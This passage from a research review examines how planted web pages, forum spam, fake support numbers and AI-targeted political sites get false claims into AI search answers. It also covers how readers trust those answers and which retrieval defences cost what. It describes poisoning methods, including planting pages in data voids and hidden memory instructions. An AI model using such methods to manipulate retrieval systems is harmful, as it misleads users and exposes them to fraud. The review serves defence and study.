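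The two studies of invented topics agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Liu and colleagues report success on nine of ten topics in their follow-up, where a single link or marker was enough to count as success. By nearly the same standard, Guerra and colleagues succeeded on 33 of 56 topics. All 33 were among the 41 topics on the more visible sites, which gives a success rate of 80% for those sites. Guerra and colleagues published one page per topic, while Liu and colleagues published three. The rates for individual answers are also close, at 32.4% and 31.0%.

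In both studies, most of the questions named the invented thing or described the false claim. This greatly affects the size of the risk, because a parent who asks whether a particular supplement is safe may get an answer that rests on the seller's own page, but must first have heard of the supplement elsewhere. Thousands of pages already compete to answer a more general question, such as which supplements are safe for children, and Guerra and colleagues deliberately left such questions out. The question about programmers was the closest either team came to one, and few products picked up the articles.

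Lack of competition is therefore a plausible reason for the contrast between the studies, but nobody has tested this on live products by varying only the amount of competing evidence. The spam study also used older models, different products and a stricter definition of success, which required a link. Guerra and colleagues say that a fair comparison must keep the topic the same, because success varied so much between topics even within data voids. One of their pages concerned a heavily reported criminal case and appeared in only one of nine answers. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single page, but it is consistent with the laboratory experiment in which Zhang, Xin and colleagues weakened PoisonedRAG by adding correct texts.

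None of these studies tests whether planted pages can lead an AI product to contradict a well-documented fact. Chen and colleagues counted links to spam and did not examine false beliefs. The programmers question is about the future, so it has no established answer yet. The nearest case may be a page that Guerra and colleagues put on their most visible site, claiming that governments use 5G masts to move people to the countryside. It appeared in none of the nine answers. Both teams avoided false claims that could hurt someone, and Guerra and colleagues say that such an experiment on a subject like the effectiveness of vaccines would raise further ethical problems. Their 31.0% is not an estimate of the chance that a planted page would change an AI product's answers about vaccines.

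## Cases of manipulation outside research

Outside research, somebody usually notices a false answer first and then has to work out where it came from, whereas researchers running an experiment already know who wrote the false page and why. Journalists and security companies have documented most of the known cases. Many of the security companies sell protection against the problem, so it matters whether anyone else has confirmed their findings.

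### Two hoaxes

In the clearest case, the journalist Thomas Germain created the misleading document himself. In February 2026, he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a made-up South Dakota championship and put himself first. He filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, according to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was not misled, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

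Germain made up the claim and published it himself, so the products could hardly have found it anywhere else. But the subject made his test easier, because almost nobody else had written about it, and only someone who asked an odd question would get the false answer. Lily Ray, a search-optimisation consultant, told Germain that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. His test doesn't show whether she is right, because an ordinary search for the same question might also have put his page first.

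Germain reviewed dozens of examples in which businesses seemed to be influencing AI answers. In May, after Google had explicitly added the manipulation of AI answers to its spam policies, Ticong (2026) wrote in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that the BBC had found similar tactics in answers about medical supplements and retirement finances. These examples matter more than the hot-dog test, but that test doesn't prove that manipulation occurred in them. Each example needs its own evidence that a particular page changed a particular answer.

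In the other hoax, in June 2026, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Futurism, a technology news site, first reported the error. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

The story had circulated on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. The forum began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by the time of the hoax, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Antipov (2026) reported in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that members posted mock tributes and fake screenshots, while others pretended in the comments to discuss a real tragedy. He also reported that the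 AI feature of Brave, another search engine, repeated the claim about Vance. Brave replied that no search engine is an oracle of truth, with or without AI, and that users should check sources. DuckDuckGo corrected its answer and said that someone had deliberately tricked its tool.

The citation connects DuckDuckGo's answer to the WKNA49 article fairly securely, but the forum's role is less certain. Tom's Guide names Reddit as the source of the answer, but the answer's two recorded citations did not include Reddit. It also describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, while Antipov describes a site disguised as a local news outlet. Whoever ran the site may have belonged to the forum or just copied its joke.

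Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blamed both the campaign and the system's poor handling of its sources. The ABC citation supports him, because the hoaxers did not plant that report and the system still presented it as evidence. He listed five outside models that DuckDuckGo's AI tools used at the time, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. Most were small models, which may have made the error more likely, but it is unclear from the list which one wrote the answer.

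The live experiments did not settle whether a planted page could make an AI product contradict a well-documented fact. This hoax did, since Trump was alive and constantly in the news. But reporters had no reason to deny the claim, just as they had no reason to deny the detail that Guerra and colleagues invented about the Singapore Airshow, so a search for his name and the disease would probably have found little except the joke. The case does not show that DuckDuckGo would have reported Trump's death to someone who asked an ordinary question about what he had done that week.

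### False support numbers and phishing links

In September 2026, three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported that fraudsters were getting false customer-support contacts into answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews. The company Vigilance Security named the campaign Dark Sourcery. Someone who asked how to cancel a flight might receive the number of a fake call centre, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). The person who answered sounded professional but charged far more than the airline would have. In other cases the operator asked for card details, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026).

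The researchers detected attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. This figure is the number of companies that fraudsters impersonated in material posted online. It does not measure how many of those companies had customers who received a false phone number from an AI product, or how many people called the numbers or lost money.

Vigilance is the only source for the 374 brands, and both news reports depend on its research. But other companies have described the same type of fraud. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (March 2026) covered false numbers in Google's answers, probably taken from obscure websites. Gizmodo reported that Aurascape, another security company, had earlier found planted material on hacked government and university sites and on YouTube and Yelp. The fraud is therefore likely real, but the claims about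 its scale come from companies with a commercial interest in it.

The researchers say they reported their findings to Google and OpenAI and that neither accepted them as a security flaw. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its vulnerability rewards programme. OpenAI closed the report because the results were not reproducible. According to Globes, most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted also declined to act, because nobody had broken into their systems.

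OpenAI's reply has some basis, because the answers do vary, but a fraudster doesn't need a reliable result. If thousands of an airline's customers asked for help and a false number appeared in only one answer in a hundred, many of them would still call it. Requiring the same answer every time is reasonable when testing for a software bug, but it is a poor way to judge this kind of harm.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) gives a rate. In June 2026, the company, which monitors the web for scams that impersonate its clients, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about how to reach the login pages of large banks and shops. It collected 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links.

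| What was counted | Malicious share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one malicious link | 1.7% | 49 |
| Individual links | 0.28% | 58 |

The share of answers is the more useful figure for a user, because each answer contained about seven links and one bad link is enough to do harm. The 95% interval for this share would be 1.3% to 2.2% if the answers were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because the questions concerned a limited set of brands. Perplexity returned the most malicious results. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a page imitating the Wells Fargo login. An AI product also recommended a fake shop to someone who had asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

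At 1.7%, a million questions of this kind would produce about 17,000 answers with a malicious link, which is a serious problem for a bank. But Netcraft does not compare this rate with ordinary search, which also sometimes returns phishing pages, so the figure cannot show whether AI answers have made the risk worse. Netcraft is also the only source for these results.

Netcraft attributes malicious links in answers to generative engine optimisation, but such a link does not show what its creator intended. Fraudsters have long built fake login pages to catch people who click on links in emails, and a search engine may index these pages without any effort by the fraudsters. In support of its interpretation, Netcraft cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which tailored pages competed with plain ones, but the experiment did not test whether tailored pages get past the defences that stop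 ordinary spam.

In the company's 2025 research, 34% of the websites in the answers did not belong to the brand in question. The fall to 1.7% in 2026 does not mean that the products became safer. The earlier test used assistants that did not browse the web, and the models often made up addresses that nobody had registered or that led to unused sites. An invented address becomes dangerous only if a fraudster registers it, whereas the malicious links in the 2026 test led to working sites that attackers controlled.

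Fake shops may be spreading in the same way. In June 2026, Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams for consumers, reported finding them in ChatGPT's answers (TechSpot, *PSA*, 2026). Again, the only source is the company that sells the checks.

### A forum that became a target

Companies that want AI products to recommend them have a reason to post on the sites from which those products retrieve advice. By June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about improving the body through supplements and other means, had banned discussion of peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take for weight loss or muscle growth. 404 Media reported that sellers had posted more inauthentic material than the moderators could handle.

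One of the moderators later told the site about a post that looked like an ordinary request for advice about cholesterol, illustrated with screenshots from an app. After other people had replied, the poster edited it to add a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used automated accounts for some of the comments. The moderator eventually deleted the thread.

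The evidence that companies targeted this forum is good, because the moderators had seen the posts and had little reason to exaggerate a problem that led to the loss of a popular subject. The example depends on one moderator's judgement of who was behind an account. It also does not show that any AI product repeated the advertising, or even that AI products were the main target, since a hidden advertisement can also reach the forum's own readers. Zhang and colleagues got an agent to name an invented compound by altering pages like these, but only in a simulation.

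The ban also took away a place where people could ask genuine questions about peptides. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers behind that simulation, told 404 Media that research agents increasingly depend on the judgement of forum moderators and Wikipedia editors. Most of these are volunteers, and the AI companies that benefit from their work do not have to help them with the spam it attracts. His colleague Tingwei Zhang argued that the problem is more for AI companies to solve. Reddit said such promotion can backfire when users notice it is not authentic.

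Paid promotion of this kind worked in at least one case, a $14 campaign that Liu and colleagues bought. Some companies use another method. Microsoft found 31 that used "Summarize with AI" buttons to place hidden instructions in an assistant's memory, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026).

### Political websites

In October 2026, VisionHeight, an Israeli threat-intelligence firm, reported a network of fake local news sites about American elections. It first described 37 websites in six states, then told CyberScoop that it had found 460 pages covering at least 14 states (*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, 2026). The sites posed as news or opinion outlets, cited one another, and repeated hundreds of times, with small changes, that a particular candidate was better on some issue.

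VisionHeight believes that the sites were written for AI systems. The text was too repetitive to interest a human reader, and the sites explicitly allowed large AI companies' crawlers, which many news publishers block. This is reasonable evidence of intent, though people who mass-produce pages for conventional search engines also write text that would not interest a human reader. The evidence of an effect is much weaker. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity had cited one of the sites as the first source for an answer, but the firm is the only source for this claim, and a single citation can't show that the campaign influenced voters. VisionHeight did not identify who was responsible.

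Researchers have argued about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to customers including AI developers, published an audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard presented each chatbot with 15 false claims that the network had spread, each as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers (12%) linked to the network's articles.

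NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems, a practice others have called "LLM grooming". The main evidence is that the sites publish an enormous amount, 3.6 million articles a year by one estimate, but have very few human readers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, all since superseded, and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The references were concentrated in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered, so the researchers attributed them to these data voids rather than to successful grooming.

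The two audits are closer on citations (12% and 8%) than on repetition (33% and 5%). The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap in repetition. NewsGuard tested only claims it knew the network had spread, and in a third of its prompts the user openly wanted help spreading them. Its 33% measures how chatbots respond under pressure, and an ordinary user would probably see fewer falsehoods. A chatbot can also pick up a widespread claim from sources other than the Pravda network, so answers that link to the network are better evidence of its influence.

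Data voids fit the experimental evidence better as an explanation of why the pages get through. Planted pages did well on live products when they had little competition, and adding correct documents made laboratory attacks much less successful. If this is right, the network has much less influence than its millions of articles suggest, because most of them compete with better sources. But the explanation does not rule out deliberate manipulation. Golebiewski and boyd described manipulators who look for data voids to fill, and publishing in bulk is one way to do that. Chatbot answers cannot show what the network's operators intend, so establishing that would take evidence from the operators themselves, such as internal documents.

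### Why the cases do not give a rate

Germain's ranking and the rabies story show that people outside research can put false claims into the answers of commercial AI products. The known cases do not show how often this happens, because they are not a representative sample. The most effective manipulation is probably the least likely to become known. A report that the president has died of rabies is absurd enough for somebody to notice and share it. A traveller who calls a false support number may discover the fraud only when the bill arrives, and someone who reads a slightly too favourable account of a supplement may never discover the manipulation.

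Other errors make the count too high. Several articles about the same incident can look like several incidents. Tom's Guide, for example, based its account of the rabies answer on Futurism's. People may also blame manipulators for mistakes the model made by itself, which are common. Security companies look for attacks and publish what they find, so their reports contain little about answers in which nothing went wrong.

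Estimating how often manipulation misleads users requires knowing the total number of answers, including the harmless ones. Netcraft has this total for login questions about large brands, put to four products in one month, but its figure does not apply to questions about health or elections. A general estimate would need a random sample of the questions people ask, and a way to trace each false answer to a page and find out why it was written. The AI companies have the questions and the retrieval records, but they would still need outside investigation to establish the motive.

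## Whether readers believe the false answers

A false answer harms readers only if they believe it or act on it. No published study appears to have followed a planted document to a changed belief or decision. Guerra et al. and Zhang et al., for example, measured only what the answers and reports contained. Reports of fraud suggest that some people do act on such answers, but not how often. The rest of the evidence about readers comes from experiments that used either a model's own mistakes or wrong answers written by the researchers.

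### Decisions based on a wrong answer

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people in the United States to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. On the first four pairs of cars, the two groups did about equally well (92% and 95% correct), and the AI group took half as long. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars. On that pair, 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI users.

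The 47% figure overstates how alert people were to errors. Of the 51 AI users, 27 chose the wrong car, all based on the tool's answers. The other 24 got correct figures because of how they worded their queries. Nobody asked the tool to recheck a wrong figure, even though the cargo space it listed for a large car was oddly small. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

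*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) found a similar result for health questions. It compared a list of ten links, an AI Overview and a conversational assistant, and people gave fewer correct answers after seeing an overview that was wrong. Earlier research cited in the paper found the same with featured snippets, the extracts that Google placed above its results before AI Overviews. Part of the effect may therefore come from putting any single answer at the top of the page.

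People are also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and incorrect ones at 3.63. The incorrect medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. When the researchers revealed that an answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by about 1.4 points, so people cared about accuracy.

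Experience with a bad source does not make people much less likely to believe it unless someone points out its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time. The questions were hard, so participants had little knowledge to rely on; an earlier group had answered only 47% correctly, with two options per question. Someone asking about an unfamiliar supplement also has little knowledge to rely on, and may never get feedback.

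### Whether citations make answers more believable

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how citations affect trust in AI answers among 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. They used Google's AI answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and varied the presentation but not the wording. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

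| Change in presentation | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One valid link replaced with an invalid one | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Confidence highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only uncertain text highlighted, instead of both certain and uncertain | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Told that few users found such answers helpful, instead of many | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Links raised trust, and making one link broken or irrelevant did not detectably lower it. The 95% interval for the effect of the bad link is about −0.05 to +0.01, so any loss of trust was probably no more than about half the increase from the links. Even participants who saw a bad link in their first answer, when they clicked and read most, did not trust the answers measurably less.

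Li and Aral call this result perhaps their most striking. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the gain was only 0.09 on a seven-point scale. Every group also saw the same text, so the experiment does not show that a citation makes people believe a false claim they would otherwise reject. Planted pages might have a larger effect than the invalid links did, because their links work and the pages support the answer.

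The paper also reports that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference was only 0.04 points and was no longer significant in a stricter check (p = 0.27). Readers seem barely more cautious when AI wrote the answer.

Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who had not worked in technology. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers from retrieval-based systems, one objectively better than the other. Naming sources increased trust most for factual and technical questions, and people largely ignored the sources for subjective questions. Many participants preferred the worse answer when it was clearer or more detailed.

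### How often readers check

People rarely open the cited sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview (26% compared with 16%). The 1% may be slightly low, because the researchers matched clicks against only the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, after the searches. The comparisons are observational, though they held up after the researchers allowed for query type and differences between people.

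People click source links more often when they know that they are judging accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked most often with ChatGPT, but still only about 12% of the time, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links in earlier studies.

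People differ sharply in how often they check a chatbot's answers, and averages hide this. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could check a chatbot's answers to six questions. 82 participants consulted sources that the chatbot had not supplied for every question, while 63 never consulted such sources. Surveys that ask only whether people ever check miss this difference. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users in May 2025, Warren and colleagues found that 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes but not always, and 14 people said they always did.

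Some AI search answers show no references for readers to check. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid queries that got an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%, but only half of those answers showed references, compared with 92% for other subjects. Aral and colleagues warn that AI search could increase errors of judgement. Their study measured what Google displayed, not what readers concluded, but the warning is a reasonable inference from other people's experiments.

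Opening a citation also protects readers less against manipulation than against the model's errors. It reveals when the model has misquoted a good source, but if the source is a planted page, the page will confirm the false claim. Readers would need to find independent evidence, as the 82 careful participants tried to do, and there may be none in a data void.

### What warnings change

General disclaimers do little to make readers more cautious about AI answers. In an experiment with about 600 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a disclaimer did not significantly change trust in AI-generated information. Discrediting the source in advance did lower trust, but a reader who trusts AI less in general may also reject correct answers. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, found that disclaimers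 made people only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion, and that the effect varied greatly with the medical scenario.

Warnings attached to a particular statement can work much better, though many people still choose wrongly. In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the tool's figures according to the probability the model had assigned to them. On the question where the tool tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% when uncertain figures appeared in red, and 58% when confident figures also appeared in green. The colours prompted people to ask again, which took them some extra time.

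That success depended on the red marks falling on the actual errors. Warren and colleagues assigned high-confidence and low-confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right. A high-confidence label raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, about as much as being correct did, and the increase was as large for wrong answers as for right ones. One of the eight users they interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer and that she didn't need to.

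Confidence signals may therefore fail, or even backfire, when the error comes from a planted document. A model that copies a false figure from a retrieved page will probably assign that figure a high probability, so highlighting based on probability would show it in green. Li and Aral told participants that green highlighting meant Google had found similar content online, and a planted page would count as similar content. Nobody has tested either kind of highlighting on answers based on planted documents.

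Showing readers the evidence itself may be more promising. Participants in *Show me the evidence* could read the evidence beside the claim, and their comments suggest that this helped them assess the AI's output more critically. This might help readers spot a weak source, such as a lone forum comment, but it would help less with a planted page that looks respectable.

The largest reduction comes from a different setting, in which a chatbot tried to persuade people of a negative belief. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale, but only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. The 95% interval for the reduction, after allowing for differences between topics, was 7.9 to 16.3 points. A planted document may not use such tactics, since it can mislead by stating something false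 in a neutral tone.

### The missing trial

Persuasion research cannot establish whether readers believe false answers that come from planted documents. In a typical study, as Jones and colleagues describe it, researchers instruct a model to change people's minds and ask them how strongly they agree with a statement before and after the conversation. Many such studies concern social and political issues, on which people often already have a view to defend. Someone who asks for an airline's phone number has no such view and may accept a false answer at once.

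A direct test would need four groups. Two would read an AI answer and two would use an ordinary list of search results. Within each pair, one group's material would come from genuine documents alone, and the other's from the same documents plus one planted page. Everyone would rate their belief in the false claim from 0 to 100 before and after. If $\Delta$ is a group's average change in belief, the extra effect of the AI answer is

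$$(\Delta_{\text{AI, planted}} - \Delta_{\text{AI, clean}}) - (\Delta_{\text{search, planted}} - \Delta_{\text{search, clean}})$$

If the planted page raised belief by 20 points among people reading AI answers and by 12 points among people using search, the extra effect of the AI answers would be 8 points.

Existing experiments provide most of the methods needed for a trial of whether readers believe false answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured beliefs before and after people used a model, compared them with a group that read information cards instead, and ended with an explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants understood it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) built mock results pages about raw milk, water fluoridation and other disputed health subjects, so participants did not have to search the live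 web. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, separated people who switched sides from those who only became more or less sure. They also found that people who moved against the AI's position had often misread it, so the trial should check how participants interpreted the answer.

The trial would have to be large because changes in belief vary widely between people. The standard deviation was 25 points in the control group of *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. At that level, an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 5 points requires about 784 people per group, or 3,136 in total. If only 31% of the AI answers contained the planted page, as in the data-void experiment, the average effect would shrink and the trial would need roughly ten times as many people. Researchers could avoid this increase by showing only answers that repeat the claim, then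 multiplying the measured effect by how often products give such answers.

Participants should also make a decision that costs them a little money, such as spending part of their payment on one of two products, because their actions may not match the beliefs they report. The false claim would have to be harmless, which limits how widely the result would apply. People have no reason to doubt an invented fact about an obscure product, so they would probably accept it more readily than a false claim about a vaccine they have already had.

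## Defences and what they cost

Readers rarely check an AI answer against its sources, so most of the protection has to come from the system that writes the answer. The system can exclude some sources, filter out suspicious text, compare which claims separate documents support, or trust some publishers more than others. Each of these defences also discards useful information, often harming people who had nothing to do with the manipulation.

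### Restricting the sources

The crudest defence is to stop the system from reading pages that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell, who studied edited documents, tested this on Co-STORM with their 176 questions by blocking eight sites that carry user-written content. This necessarily stops their attack, which relied on adding text to such sites.

Blocking caused only a tiny measured loss in report quality, although the paper's abstract lists worse reports as a drawback. An automatic grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and did not search for replacements. Zhang and colleagues argue that the grader mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so it could miss the loss of first-hand experience. They are probably right, since someone who wants to cancel a broadband contract may learn more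 from people who have done it than from the company. But they did not measure that loss, which would mainly affect people whose questions are discussed only on forums. A blocklist also misses hacked sites and any open site that nobody thought to list.

A stricter approach is to let the system read only approved documents. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this for an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from a web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

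| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among those that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The comparison in the second row is unfair because reviewers could flag vetted articles only as outdated, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The gap in coverage is also unusually wide because nobody had updated the archive since 2013. However, of the vetted system's answers that failed to address the question, 87% contained a statement that the material was insufficient. Such an answer is safer than one based on a partisan blog, but it leaves people who ask about recent events without the information they wanted.

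A milder option is to tell the model which sites to prefer. When the Icelandic team gave the model a list of trusted sites, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. An operator who wants a list to have much effect probably has to enforce it in the search itself.

### Filtering documents and answers

Filters are meant to remove planted text while keeping the rest of the source. Zhang and colleagues tested three statistical measures of how predictable the wording was, including perplexity, on 300 snippets of genuine user-written text with promotional text added and 300 unaltered snippets of the same length. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random altered snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. The three measures scored between 0.615 and 0.675, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

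Achieving even these weak scores requires a filter that flags unusually predictable text, because the altered snippets were more predictable than the genuine ones. An ordinary perplexity filter discards garbled, unpredictable text, so it would remove genuine posts first. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) found that defences based on rewording also fail against naturally worded planted texts.

The Cornell paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates for a working filter, but its averages and spreads allow a rough estimate. If the perplexity scores follow bell curves, a filter that catches half of the altered snippets also discards about 31% of the genuine ones. If one snippet in 100 is altered, the filter discards about 62 genuine snippets for each altered one it catches. Among genuine snippets, it would most often discard those by forum users who write fluently.

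Another language model could judge each snippet instead. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening every retrieved page would increase an agent's model calls by 33% to 61%, while screening only user-written pages would increase them by 7% to 11%. They did not report how many altered snippets this would catch. A smaller, specially trained classifier would need less compute, but nobody has the labelled examples to train it, and it might discard genuine advice that names a brand.

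A filter can also examine the retrieved passages as a group and block the answer when their relevance scores look abnormal. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tuned such a filter to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. It blocked 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim when one text was planted per question, but none when five were planted. This is probably because a single planted text stands out from the other passages, while five leave few or no genuine passages to compare them with.

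Checking the finished report did not work either. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with the clean report on the same question, using a similarity score where identical texts get 1. For Co-STORM the average was 0.857, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.723. That comparison favours the attack, because reports on different questions ought to differ more. But adding one name to a long report will hardly change its overall similarity score, and an operator would not normally have a clean report for comparison. Checking each recommended company might work better, but it would take more time.

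Tracing a false answer to the texts that caused it can prevent a repeat. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a method that does this using a user's report of the wrong answer. It still worked when the user misremembered the wording. Because tracing starts with a report, it doesn't protect people who believed the answer before someone reported it.

### Answering from each document separately

In an ordinary system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A false passage can then corrupt only the answer generated from it.

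The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where each passage in effect casts a vote. Suppose the system retrieves $k$ passages and a manipulator controls $k'$ of them, which leaves $k-k'$ honest votes. If the leading answer among the honest votes has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the manipulator cannot change the result when

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

When one of ten passages is false, the leading answer among the other nine needs a margin of at least two votes to be guaranteed to win. If those nine votes split five to three, with one for a third answer, the false passage can only narrow the lead to five to four. If they split five to four, it can create a tie. The required margin grows as the manipulator controls more passages.

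| False passages out of ten | Honest votes left | Lead needed among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6, which is impossible |

The guarantee also fails when there is only one passage, because a manipulator who controls it determines the answer. A data void has nearly the same effect. If the system retrieves ten passages but nine contain nothing about the invented supplement, those nine are left out of the vote and the seller's page determines the answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from documents in which false passages outnumber the useful ones.

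For questions with free-text answers, RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps the common ones and has the model write a final answer using only those. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least $\min(0.2n,\,3)$ answers, where $n$ is the number of passages for which the model did not abstain. With ten such passages the threshold is two, so a falsehood from a single passage is removed. With five or fewer, the threshold is one or less and the falsehood is kept, though the model may still reject it. The filter is therefore weakest when few passages yield an answer, which is also when planted pages are most effective.

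Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with one false passage in ten. Using Mistral-7B, an older model, RobustRAG answered 71% of recent news questions correctly when nobody interfered, about the same as an undefended system (69%). For 38% of the questions, it could guarantee a correct answer whatever the false passage said. In a test against one actual attack with false text, it reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 15%. These results are good for a small number of false passages, but RobustRAG could not guarantee a correct answer to the other 62% of questions, often because the honest sources did not agree by a wide enough margin.

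Defences slow the system down and lower the quality of its answers. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. Its keyword method also lowered the average quality score of short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, because keywords preserve little of a longer text. Accuracy falls most on questions that combine facts from several documents, since no single passage contains the answer. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RobustRAG cut Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions, which are of this kind, from 81% to 46%.

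### Successors to RobustRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), from a team that includes several of the same researchers, keeps the separate answers but replaces the keyword count. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other, prefers higher-ranked pages in a tie, and passes those documents on in full. This preserves much more detail. With Llama 3.2 3B, biographies scored 73, compared with 56 for RobustRAG, and the score stayed above 70 when one document in ten contained hidden instructions.

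The mathematical guarantee applies when at most a fifth of the documents are false and the contradiction checker makes few errors. The defence suits factual questions better than recommendations. Two honest pages may recommend different restaurants without contradicting each other, and a false page could recommend an invented restaurant without contradicting either of them.

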